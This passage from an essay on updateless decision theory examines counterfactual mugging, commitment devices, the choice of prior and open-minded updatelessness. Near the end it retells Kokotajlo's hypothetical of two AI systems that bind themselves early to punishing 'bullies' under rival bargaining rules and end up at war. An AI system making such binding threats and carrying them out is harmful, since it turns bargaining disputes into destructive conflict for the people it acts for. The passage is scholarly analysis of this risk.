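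Dai's first formula had a flaw, which he corrected in February 2010. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* illustrates the flaw with a game. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and lets her choose $10 or $20, but she gets nothing unless a simulation of her that sees the other side makes the same choice. If she gives probability q to choosing $20 if shown the other side, then choosing $20 is worth 20q and choosing $10 is worth 10(1 − q). When q is below one third, the original formula makes her choose $10, although she would do better to choose $20 whichever side she sees.

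In the corrected version, she chooses a whole policy f, which assigns an output to every input. Its value is

Σ M(f, E) · U(E).

Always choosing $20 is worth $20, always choosing $10 is worth $10, and mixing them is worth nothing. The agent adopts the best policy and then takes the action it assigns to the input she receives. McAllister observes that once she knows which policy is best, she never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

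This formula has the same form as Meacham's. Both theories evaluate complete policies by probabilities that later observations don't change, and then use those observations to look up what to do. They differ mainly in three respects:

- **What the probabilities are.** Meacham uses credences that the agent once had, or that he thinks she should have had without any evidence. Dai's designer builds the probabilities into the algorithm.
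- **How the agent's choice matters.** Meacham allows causal and evidential versions. Dai counts whatever follows logically from the algorithm's output, including what any equivalent program does. A prediction from an old scan is no obstacle if Omega computed the same thing that the agent computes now.
- **Uncertainty about mathematics.** Dai's algorithm can be unsure of an arithmetical fact, such as a digit of pi that nobody has calculated. Credences of the usual kind leave no room for this, since they give every mathematical truth a probability of one.

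### Three grounds for paying

According to LessWrong's entry, an agent who follows UDT behaves "as if it had made all commitments which it would have liked to make". Leong objects that Nesov's agent did not make these commitments, and that she is $100 richer if she therefore refuses to pay.

The strength of his objection depends on what the agent did before the coin fell. Ruth actually made a resolution about this game, so if the coin lands tails, she can point to a decision she made knowing the odds. Under resolute choice, that decision is a reason to pay, though Gauthier and Bratman do not count it as one.

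Now suppose Gail had never heard of Omega but resolved last year to follow any policy she would have wanted to adopt beforehand. She too can point to something she did, but she has to work out whether it covers this game. Leong allows that a general resolution might apply even to a mugging Omega set up before Gail was born, as long as she made the resolution before learning of the game. An EDT agent could have good reason to make one. A CDT agent would expect to lose by making a resolution that covered earlier predictions.

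Nesov's agent can point only to a fact about what she would have done. In ordinary life, we give such facts little weight. Imagine your house gets through the year without a fire, and an insurer you have never heard of sends you a bill for $100. The insurer explains that it would have rebuilt the house after a fire, because it could tell that you would pay this bill. Even if you agree that you would have signed up if asked in January, you would probably not think you owed the money. If you did pay, you would more likely do so out of fairness to an insurer that had really carried the risk than out of respect for a contract you would have signed.

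The point is more uncomfortable when the missing commitment is a threat. In an example from LessWrong's entry, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Suppose Bob would certainly steal $50 from someone who would let the theft pass, but only one time in twenty from someone who would take revenge, and that revenge would cost Alice another $200. Being vengeful then costs her 0.05 × $250 = $12.50 on average, compared with $50 for being forgiving. Now suppose Bob steals the money anyway. Under standard game theory, Alice should let it go because revenge can no longer benefit her, but UDT recommends carrying out the threat.

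Now suppose Alice never threatened anyone, and Bob is just a good judge of character. The calculation doesn't change, so under UDT she should still spend $200 hunting him down. It is hard to believe that a threat she never made obliges her to do this.

A supporter of UDT can reply that Alice's reason for acting doesn't depend on any threat. Dai's formula contains probabilities, utilities and policies, but no term for commitments. If an agent should follow the policy that is best according to a certain prior, she should do so whether or not she ever committed to it. "What she would have committed to" then describes the policy but gives no reason to follow it.

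This answers Leong's objection as he states it, but it also removes the support the commitment-device argument was supposed to provide. That argument began with someone who had a good reason to buy a device. If UDT doesn't require that anyone was ever in that position, it needs another reason for judging policies by the prior.

In one situation, someone really was in a position to commit before the coin was tossed. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests that an artificial agent should do what its creator would want. While writing the code, the creator doesn't know how any coin will fall, and would want the agent to pay Omega. The creator can make that commitment on the agent's behalf, and if the agent then pays, it does so because of a commitment that was actually made. Another reader calls this "pass the buck" decision theory, but Nesov's agent has no creator to defer to.

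### The great commitment

If a real commitment is a better reason to act than an imaginary one, the obvious remedy is to make a real one now that covers everything. Elias Schmied proposes this in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*. He asks readers to commit, on the count of three, to always doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the great commitment.

Schmied thinks people can do this. Telling yourself at night that you will get up early can cause you to get up, and he expects the great commitment to work in a similar way, as a lasting attachment to acting as your past self would have wished. He says readers who make it will behave just as FDT recommends, without believing that they can change the past or that an act that leaves them worse off is rational. He doesn't think this framing is ultimately correct, because he believes nobody can fully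 defend these choices without some metaphysics.

Dai objects in the comments that the argument concedes too much. He doesn't want to accept that we should force our future selves to be irrational unless we first rule out the simpler view that we should just do what is rational at all times. Schmied replies that he is offering a way to begin a conversation, not a replacement for Dai's view.

One reader wonders about having just committed to "always saying $9" in a $10 ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide the money and both get nothing if the other rejects the division. Having committed to accept no less than $9 is good if the proposer knows this and has made no commitment of his own. But if he has committed to keeping $9 himself, both get nothing. So the instruction to do whatever it would have been good to commit to doesn't yet tell two people who both follow it how to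 divide the money. Schmied expects further research to settle such details, but until it does, he can't show that the commitment always agrees with FDT.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent may already know the result of the coin toss when she commits herself. In December 1903 the Wright brothers tossed a coin to decide who would try to fly first, and Wilbur won. Gail learned this at school. This morning she makes the great commitment, and in the afternoon Omega asks her for $100. It explains that it would have given her $10,000 if Orville had won the toss, provided that she would pay if Wilbur won.

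This morning, Gail would not have bought a device to make her pay in this game. She already knew that Wilbur had won, so the device would have cost her $100 and gained her nothing. Given her credences this morning, the best policy is to pay only in games that depend on tosses whose results she didn't know. But she should pay in this game under UDT if it uses a prior from before she learned about the toss.

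We can therefore understand the great commitment in two ways. She might be committing herself to whatever policy is best by her present credences. That is clearly a good commitment if she can manage it and it has no downside, but she will then refuse to pay in the game about the Wright brothers, so she won't match UDT. Or she might be committing herself to whatever would have been good from some earlier standpoint, before she knew who won. That matches UDT, but she has no reason to prefer it this morning, since it only adds a chance of losing $100.

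Schmied seems to want the broader commitment. He objects that MacAskill's proposal to evaluate acts and dispositions separately would fail in muggings that the agent didn't anticipate, where the coin could never have fallen the other way. He wants the agent to work out in each new situation what it would have been good to commit to. But he defends the great commitment as good by definition, which is true only of the narrower one.

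His claim that the commitment matches FDT in practice is easier to defend. As he points out, a predictor who relied on old evidence threatens hardly anyone, since nobody has studied us closely enough to distinguish people who would make the great commitment from people who already follow FDT. Games about tosses whose results we already know are also unlikely. If Gail thinks she has a one-in-a-million chance of ever facing one, the broader commitment costs her only a hundredth of a cent more than the narrower one. She might reasonably choose it because a rule without exceptions is easier to keep.

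Neither version helps Nesov's agent, who first considers the matter when Omega is already asking for her money.

### How much of updateless decision theory the device argument supports

Suppose a shopkeeper offers an agent, for every possible policy, a free device that would bind her to it. She will choose the device for the policy that is best by her current credences. In effect, she becomes a follower of UDT with those credences as her prior, but with exceptions that depend on her current decision theory. If she follows CDT, she will make an exception for predictors who have already gathered their evidence, as Son-of-CDT does. If she follows EDT, she will make an exception wherever her choice of device is no evidence of what a predictor has done.

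Even without the bridge premise, the commitment-device argument supports becoming updateless from now on about whatever one doesn't yet know. The conclusion that an agent should pay without a device requires further premises, and how many depends on her history.

| The agent who has lost the toss | Did she ever have reason to bind herself to pay? | What she must accept in order to pay without a device |
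|---|---|---|
| Ruth, who resolved to pay in this game | Yes, the day before the toss | The bridge premise |
| Gail, if she made her general resolution before learning how the coin fell | Yes, when she made the resolution | The bridge premise, and that her resolution covers this game |
| Nesov's agent, who never thought about such games | Only if someone had told her about the game in time | The bridge premise, extended to devices she never had the chance to buy |
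| Someone who has known the result for as long as she has been able to commit herself to anything | No | That she should judge policies by probabilities she did not hold at any time when she could have made a commitment |

Nesov's agent never bought a device or turned one down, so to extend the device argument to her we have to imagine an earlier self who knew about the game. We also have to decide whether this earlier self had seen how the coin landed, because she would have bought the device if she hadn't and declined it if she had. The argument gives no reason to consult one of these selves rather than the other.

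Even this doesn't help the agent in the last row. UDT may still recommend that she pay, if its prior gives enough weight to the coin having landed heads. But whenever she could have visited the shopkeeper, she already knew that the coin had landed tails, so she would have refused the device even if it were free.

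## Which earlier standpoint deserves deference

Anyone who wants to act as an earlier self would have wished must say which earlier self she means. Choosing one who didn't know the result of the coin toss isn't enough, because earlier selves who didn't know it can still have assigned it different probabilities.

### A biased coin

Suppose Omega owns two coins. The first lands heads once in 1,000 tosses, and the second lands tails once in 1,000. Omega picks one at random and tosses it on the usual terms. The agent learns the terms on Monday. On Tuesday she learns that Omega picked the first coin, and on Wednesday that it landed tails. Omega then asks for $100.

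On Monday she thinks heads and tails equally likely, so paying on tails is worth the usual $4,950.

On Tuesday she still doesn't know the result, but paying is now worth

0.001 × 10,000 − 0.999 × 100 = −$89.90.

If she asks on Wednesday what she would have committed to, the answer depends on which earlier day she considers. She would have committed to paying on Monday but to refusing on Tuesday. Paying breaks even when the chance of heads is 100/10,100, or about 0.99%, and the first coin's chance of heads is about a tenth of that.

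A supporter of UDT might reply that the two selves needn't disagree, since a policy can depend on which coin Omega picked. The $4,950 is the value of paying on tails whichever coin it was. Suppose that on heads Omega considers what the agent would have done if the same coin had fallen tails. Then on Monday she can do better with a policy of paying only if Omega picked the second coin. That policy is worth $4,994.95, so both selves now tell her to refuse.

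This reply depends on how Omega awards the prize. Suppose instead that on heads, whichever coin it tossed, Omega considers what she would do on hearing that the first coin had fallen tails. On Monday, paying in that situation is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.4995 × 100 = $4,950.05,

and on Tuesday it is still worth −$89.90. Almost all of the prize money comes from cases in which Omega picked the second coin. Monday's self counts those cases, and Tuesday's self knows that they didn't happen.

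Deferring to whichever self knew the true chance of heads but not the result would not settle the matter. Meacham mentions a principle of this kind, that an agent's credences should match what she thinks the chances are, but chances change too. The chance of heads was one half before Omega picked a coin and one in 1,000 afterwards, so Monday's self and Tuesday's self were both right about the chance at the time.

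### How far to go back

Carlsmith raises several problems for anyone who tries to return to an earlier standpoint, including how far back to go. If the agent should set aside what she learned on Wednesday, it is unclear why she should keep what she learned on Tuesday, last year, or at school.

The earlier standpoint may also be one that nobody ever occupied. Before Gail learned that Wilbur Wright won the toss, she was a small child who had never heard of the Wright brothers. She never understood Omega's terms while also thinking that Orville was just as likely to have won, so we have to construct that standpoint for her.

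Earlier selves may also have been ignorant or held beliefs the agent now rejects. Suppose that at age nine she was convinced that any coin tossed for her benefit lands tails 995 times in 1,000. Given that belief, paying on a fair coin has an expected value of 0.005 × 10,000 − 0.995 × 100 = −$49.50, so she should refuse. Few people would want her to defer to the child. But if she ignores the child because the child's beliefs were unreasonable, she is deferring to a standard of reasonable belief, and it matters little whether she ever met that standard.

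Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which judges strategies by the agent's initial credences, faces the same choice. He considers three ways to understand those credences:

- They could be the first credences she actually had. Meacham finds this uncomfortable because it seems arbitrary to use her first credences and not, say, her last.
- They could be the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. He finds this more attractive.
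- They could be the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation, a suggestion he credits to Dennis Whitcomb. The theory would then tell her to act as an ideal observer would advise.

The second option takes her back to before both Monday and Tuesday, but it doesn't guarantee an answer. Meacham notes that objective Bayesians think everyone should start from the same credences, while subjective Bayesians allow different people to start from different ones. If the subjective Bayesians are right, two people who have seen the same things might have to treat Omega differently because one started with a higher credence in heads.

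The second and third options also weaken the connection to commitment devices, since neither requires a self who could ever have adopted one.

### Muggings on a digit of pi

Returning to an earlier standpoint is even harder when the fact the agent must set aside is mathematical, as when Omega asks for $100 because a digit of pi is odd. The chance of an even digit was always zero. To find a standpoint that favours paying, the agent has to go back to a time when she had not yet worked out whether the digit was odd.

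Her answer may then depend on which digit of pi Omega uses. She can easily imagine not knowing the trillionth digit, but she has known since school that pi begins with 3, and Demski thinks it sensible to refuse if Omega uses that first digit. He sees no sharp line between these cases. He says an agent might pay or refuse if Omega uses the fifth digit, and that neither choice is simply right or wrong.

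An agent who can still calculate the digit has a reason not to. Suppose she knows about the game in advance and will act on whatever she finds. If the digit is odd, she will find that out and refuse to pay. Omega can work that out, so if the digit is even, she will get nothing. By calculating the digit, she gives up a gamble with an expected value of $4,950.

Ordinarily, a decision-maker can't expect free information to make her worse off, because she can ignore it and act as she would have without it. Here she can't ignore it unless something holds her to the act she would have chosen in ignorance. Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with Demski, describes an agent who expects to need the trillionth digit only if a quiz-show host asks for it. She could plan to calculate the digit on the show and then forget it. Most mathematical knowledge has too many uses for such a plan to work.

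This is one reason Demski has become pessimistic about ideas like UDT for agents with limited reasoning. An agent who knew every mathematical truth from the start could put them all into her prior and remain updateless only about coin flips. Real agents are still learning how to reason, so there was never a time when they knew all of mathematics but had not yet observed anything.

### When an agent becomes updateless

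Demski accepts that UDT recommends refusing if the agent's prior includes the fact that the coin fell tails. So the muggings an agent refuses depend on what she, or whoever made her, knew when she became updateless. In the biased-coin case, someone who adopts UDT on Monday and keeps Monday's probabilities will pay on Wednesday, while someone who adopts it on Tuesday will refuse, even if both now know and want the same things.

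Demski tolerates a finite number of refusals. That may be a fair way to judge an agent's whole career, but it doesn't help her decide on Wednesday whether she should have stopped updating on Monday or Tuesday.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove a result that might seem to help. They ask when an agent would not want to modify herself. For any policy that involves self-modification, they define an effective policy that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. For example, if the original policy has a robot rewire itself, the effective policy has the robot only pretend to do so and then behave as the rewired robot would have. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility.

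The proof is that whenever an agent who follows UDT considers a policy of modifying herself, the effective version of that policy is also available and worth just as much. So she never strictly prefers to modify herself.

Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because it applies to the corrected form of UDT, in which the agent chooses a complete policy in one calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one to work something out. Dai's original version, which chooses one act at a time, is more realistic in this respect. To prove the result for that version, they have to assume that the agent's separate choices always coordinate. They regard this assumption as too bold to explain why the agent should trust herself.

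Both proofs use a single prior throughout, which is the more important limit when choosing between standpoints. They apply equally to an agent who keeps Monday's probabilities and to one who keeps Tuesday's. Each agent will be content to stay as she is, so her contentment can't show which of them started with the right probabilities.

### Paying every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gives a case in which keeping the same prior becomes harder to defend as time passes. Omega asks an agent for $100 because a coin landed tails, and she pays. A week later Omega asks again because of the same toss, and says it will return every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000 every week, provided that she would have paid every week on tails.

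Under UDT, she should keep paying. After 100 weeks she has lost $10,000, but under her prior she was equally likely to have gained $1,000,000, so the policy looks as good as it did on the first day. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then, and to feel worse if Omega uses a digit of pi. Someone who would pay once but not a hundred times can't easily justify the difference by the prior, because if each dollar is equally valuable, a hundred payments are a hundred times as good a bargain as one.

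In a second case, the agent's prior gives a probability of one half to living on Earth and one half to living in Lizard World. The lizards admire agents who act on what they have learned, and they reward anyone whose policy is to do so everywhere outside Lizard World. The agent finds herself on Earth, where Omega asks her for $100. If the lizards' reward would have been worth more than $4,950, then under UDT she should refuse, even though she can see that she isn't in Lizard World.

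Making Lizard World less likely doesn't remove the problem. At a probability of one in a million, a reward of just under $5 billion would have the same effect. Demski points out that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what sort of world she is in, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. So UDT recommends paying Omega only if nothing else in the prior outweighs the $4,950. This is especially difficult for Meacham's second option, because credences formed on no evidence rule out very little.

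Demski considers a requirement he calls Eventual Learning, under which an agent may ignore a fact for a while but must eventually take account of it. She would then eventually stop paying for the single toss, but he hopes she could still learn to pay when Omega uses a new coin each time. However, the requirement sets no deadline, so an agent who takes account of every fact immediately also meets it, and she refuses to pay on the first day. Demski doesn't present it as a settled rule of rationality.

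An imagined critic in the same essay objects that UDT sacrifices money in the actual world only for a good reason, which Eventual Learning tells the agent to ignore. Demski answers that a reason supplied by the prior is good only if the prior is good. When we describe the mugging, we say that the coin is fair and so assume that the agent's prior fits the case, but real agents have no assurance that their priors fit.

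Demski imagines an AI system whose makers want it to use their own prior but have only narrowed that prior down to two candidates. They would want the system to find out which candidate was theirs rather than keep dividing its efforts between the two. Demski thinks people are in much the same position, still working out which prior they ought to use.

### When the earlier reasoning was poor

When Ruth learns that the coin fell tails, she learns something her plan allowed for. It would be different if she discovered that she had miscalculated or had overlooked a possibility that should have changed the plan. So one can defer to the earlier standpoint on how to respond to each outcome without keeping its mistakes.

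In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin develop this idea for agents who come to think of possibilities they had never considered. A closed-minded agent sticks to her plan regardless. An open-minded agent asks what probabilities she should have started with, given all the possibilities she now recognises. Among the policies that fit what she has already done, she then follows the one that is best by those probabilities.

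Suppose that Ruth resolved to pay without ever having thought of No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. She hears of No-mega only after losing the toss, and decides that she should have thought the two beings equally likely. Being someone who pays was then worth

0.5 × 4,950 − 0.5 × 10,000 = −$2,525,

so if she is open-minded, she keeps her $100. The news that the coin fell tails would not have released her by itself.

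Macé and colleagues work through a game of Chicken, in which Alice and an opponent drive towards each other and each may dare or swerve. The opponent can predict Alice's policy and moves first. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves when the opponent dares, and nothing if she dares when the opponent swerves. She plans to dare whatever happens, since an opponent who foresees this will swerve. But the opponent dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that some opponents might be crazy and dare no matter what.

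Let p be the probability she thinks she should have assigned to her opponent being crazy. Always daring is worth −10p, and swerving when the opponent dares is worth −1. If she is open-minded, she swerves when p is above one tenth. At p = ½, for example, always daring is worth −5, which is worse than −1.

This leaves her open to exploitation. A sane opponent who knows how she thinks can dare to make her consider the crazy type, and she will swerve. She loses 1 to an opponent who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and follow the policy that is best by her revised prior. They describe a second kind of agent, who refuses to revise her plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit her, but they prefer the first kind.

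Ruth is vulnerable in the same way. If Omega foresees that, on tails, someone will tell her about No-mega and she will then refuse to pay, it will give her nothing on heads. A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objects more generally that any way of revoking a commitment reduces its value. Macé and colleagues reply that the agent gives up no expected value, because she does what would have been best by the probabilities she now thinks she should have started with. This is true by her revised prior, but it won't satisfy someone who still trusts the original one.

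One proposal for revising the probabilities is to keep the ratios between the old possibilities unchanged when a new one is added. If Ruth had thought heads and tails equally likely and now realises that a coin might land on its edge, she could give the edge 2% and heads and tails 49% each. Critics object that a new possibility can bear on the old comparison. If it occurs to her that Omega's coin might have two tails, she should think heads less likely relative to tails than before.

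In a comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the three people who proposed open-mindedness says that it also covers people who change their minds about how to set a prior. That would let the agent overrule her superstitious nine-year-old self, but it would not help her choose between her Monday and Tuesday standpoints in the biased-coin case. On Monday she already knew that Omega might pick the first coin, and her reasoning was sound, so an open-minded agent who starts from Monday still pays.

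The case is harder when a digit of pi replaces the coin, and Macé and colleagues set aside uncertainty about logic and mathematics. An agent who calculates the digit learns an outcome, much as she does when she sees a coin, but she also fills a gap in her earlier reasoning. She should pay if she treats her ignorance of the digit as ordinary uncertainty, but correct it and refuse if she treats it as a failure to think hard enough. She can't choose between these descriptions just by distinguishing learning an outcome from correcting poor reasoning.

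### Committing too early

Soto argues that no rule of this kind escapes a basic trade-off. Disregarding a fact lets an agent coordinate with the selves she would have been had the fact been different, which is how payers are rewarded on heads. But it can leave her less able to deal with the world she is in. Many partly updateless theories lie between disregarding everything and disregarding nothing. One agent might disregard coin flips but not digits of pi, while another does the opposite.

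Soto argues that she can't solve the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because her decision would depend on what she had learned. If she finds that the digit is odd, she will want to use that fact and keep her $100. Omega will have predicted this, so she has already lost the benefit of disregarding it. If her decision doesn't depend on what she learns, she isn't using the information. How much she should disregard therefore depends on which situations she expects to face, and she must already have a prior to form those expectations.

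The trade-off becomes dangerous when several agents face it together. In Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does can avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will drive straight and win. A driver who visibly commits to driving straight before learning anything about the other may win. But if both drivers throw out their steering wheels before either sees the other do it, they crash. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes how agents who care only about consequences can end up racing to commit first.

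An agent counts as first if she commits before learning about the other agent's commitments. Merely committing earlier in time is not enough. Even thinking hard about what a rival would do can count as learning. Soto describes an agent who realises this while deliberating and commits at once, for fear of working out something that would weaken her position.

Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish bullies severely. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give. The other judges demands by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different rule for dividing gains. When they meet years later, they go to war.

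The two rules can give different results even in simple cases. Suppose A and B must agree on how to divide $100 or get nothing, and B has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives each $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes their gains proportional to the most each could gain, which is $100 for A and $50 for B, so A gets $66.67 and B gets $33.33. If A has committed to the second rule and B to the first, they will claim $116.67 between them, and each will regard the other as the bully.

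Kokotajlo thinks both sides would gain if everyone learned more before committing, but each can gain at the other's expense by committing sooner. He isn't certain that this is a big problem. Still, it counts against a general rule of deferring to the earliest available standpoint. The risk of committing too early is easy to miss in counterfactual mugging, because Omega is honest and the agent can know the terms and the odds before the toss, with little else to find out. In Chicken, the self who commits first may know almost nothing about the other driver.

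Kokotajlo adds that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. He is now glad he had no way to make the resolution binding.
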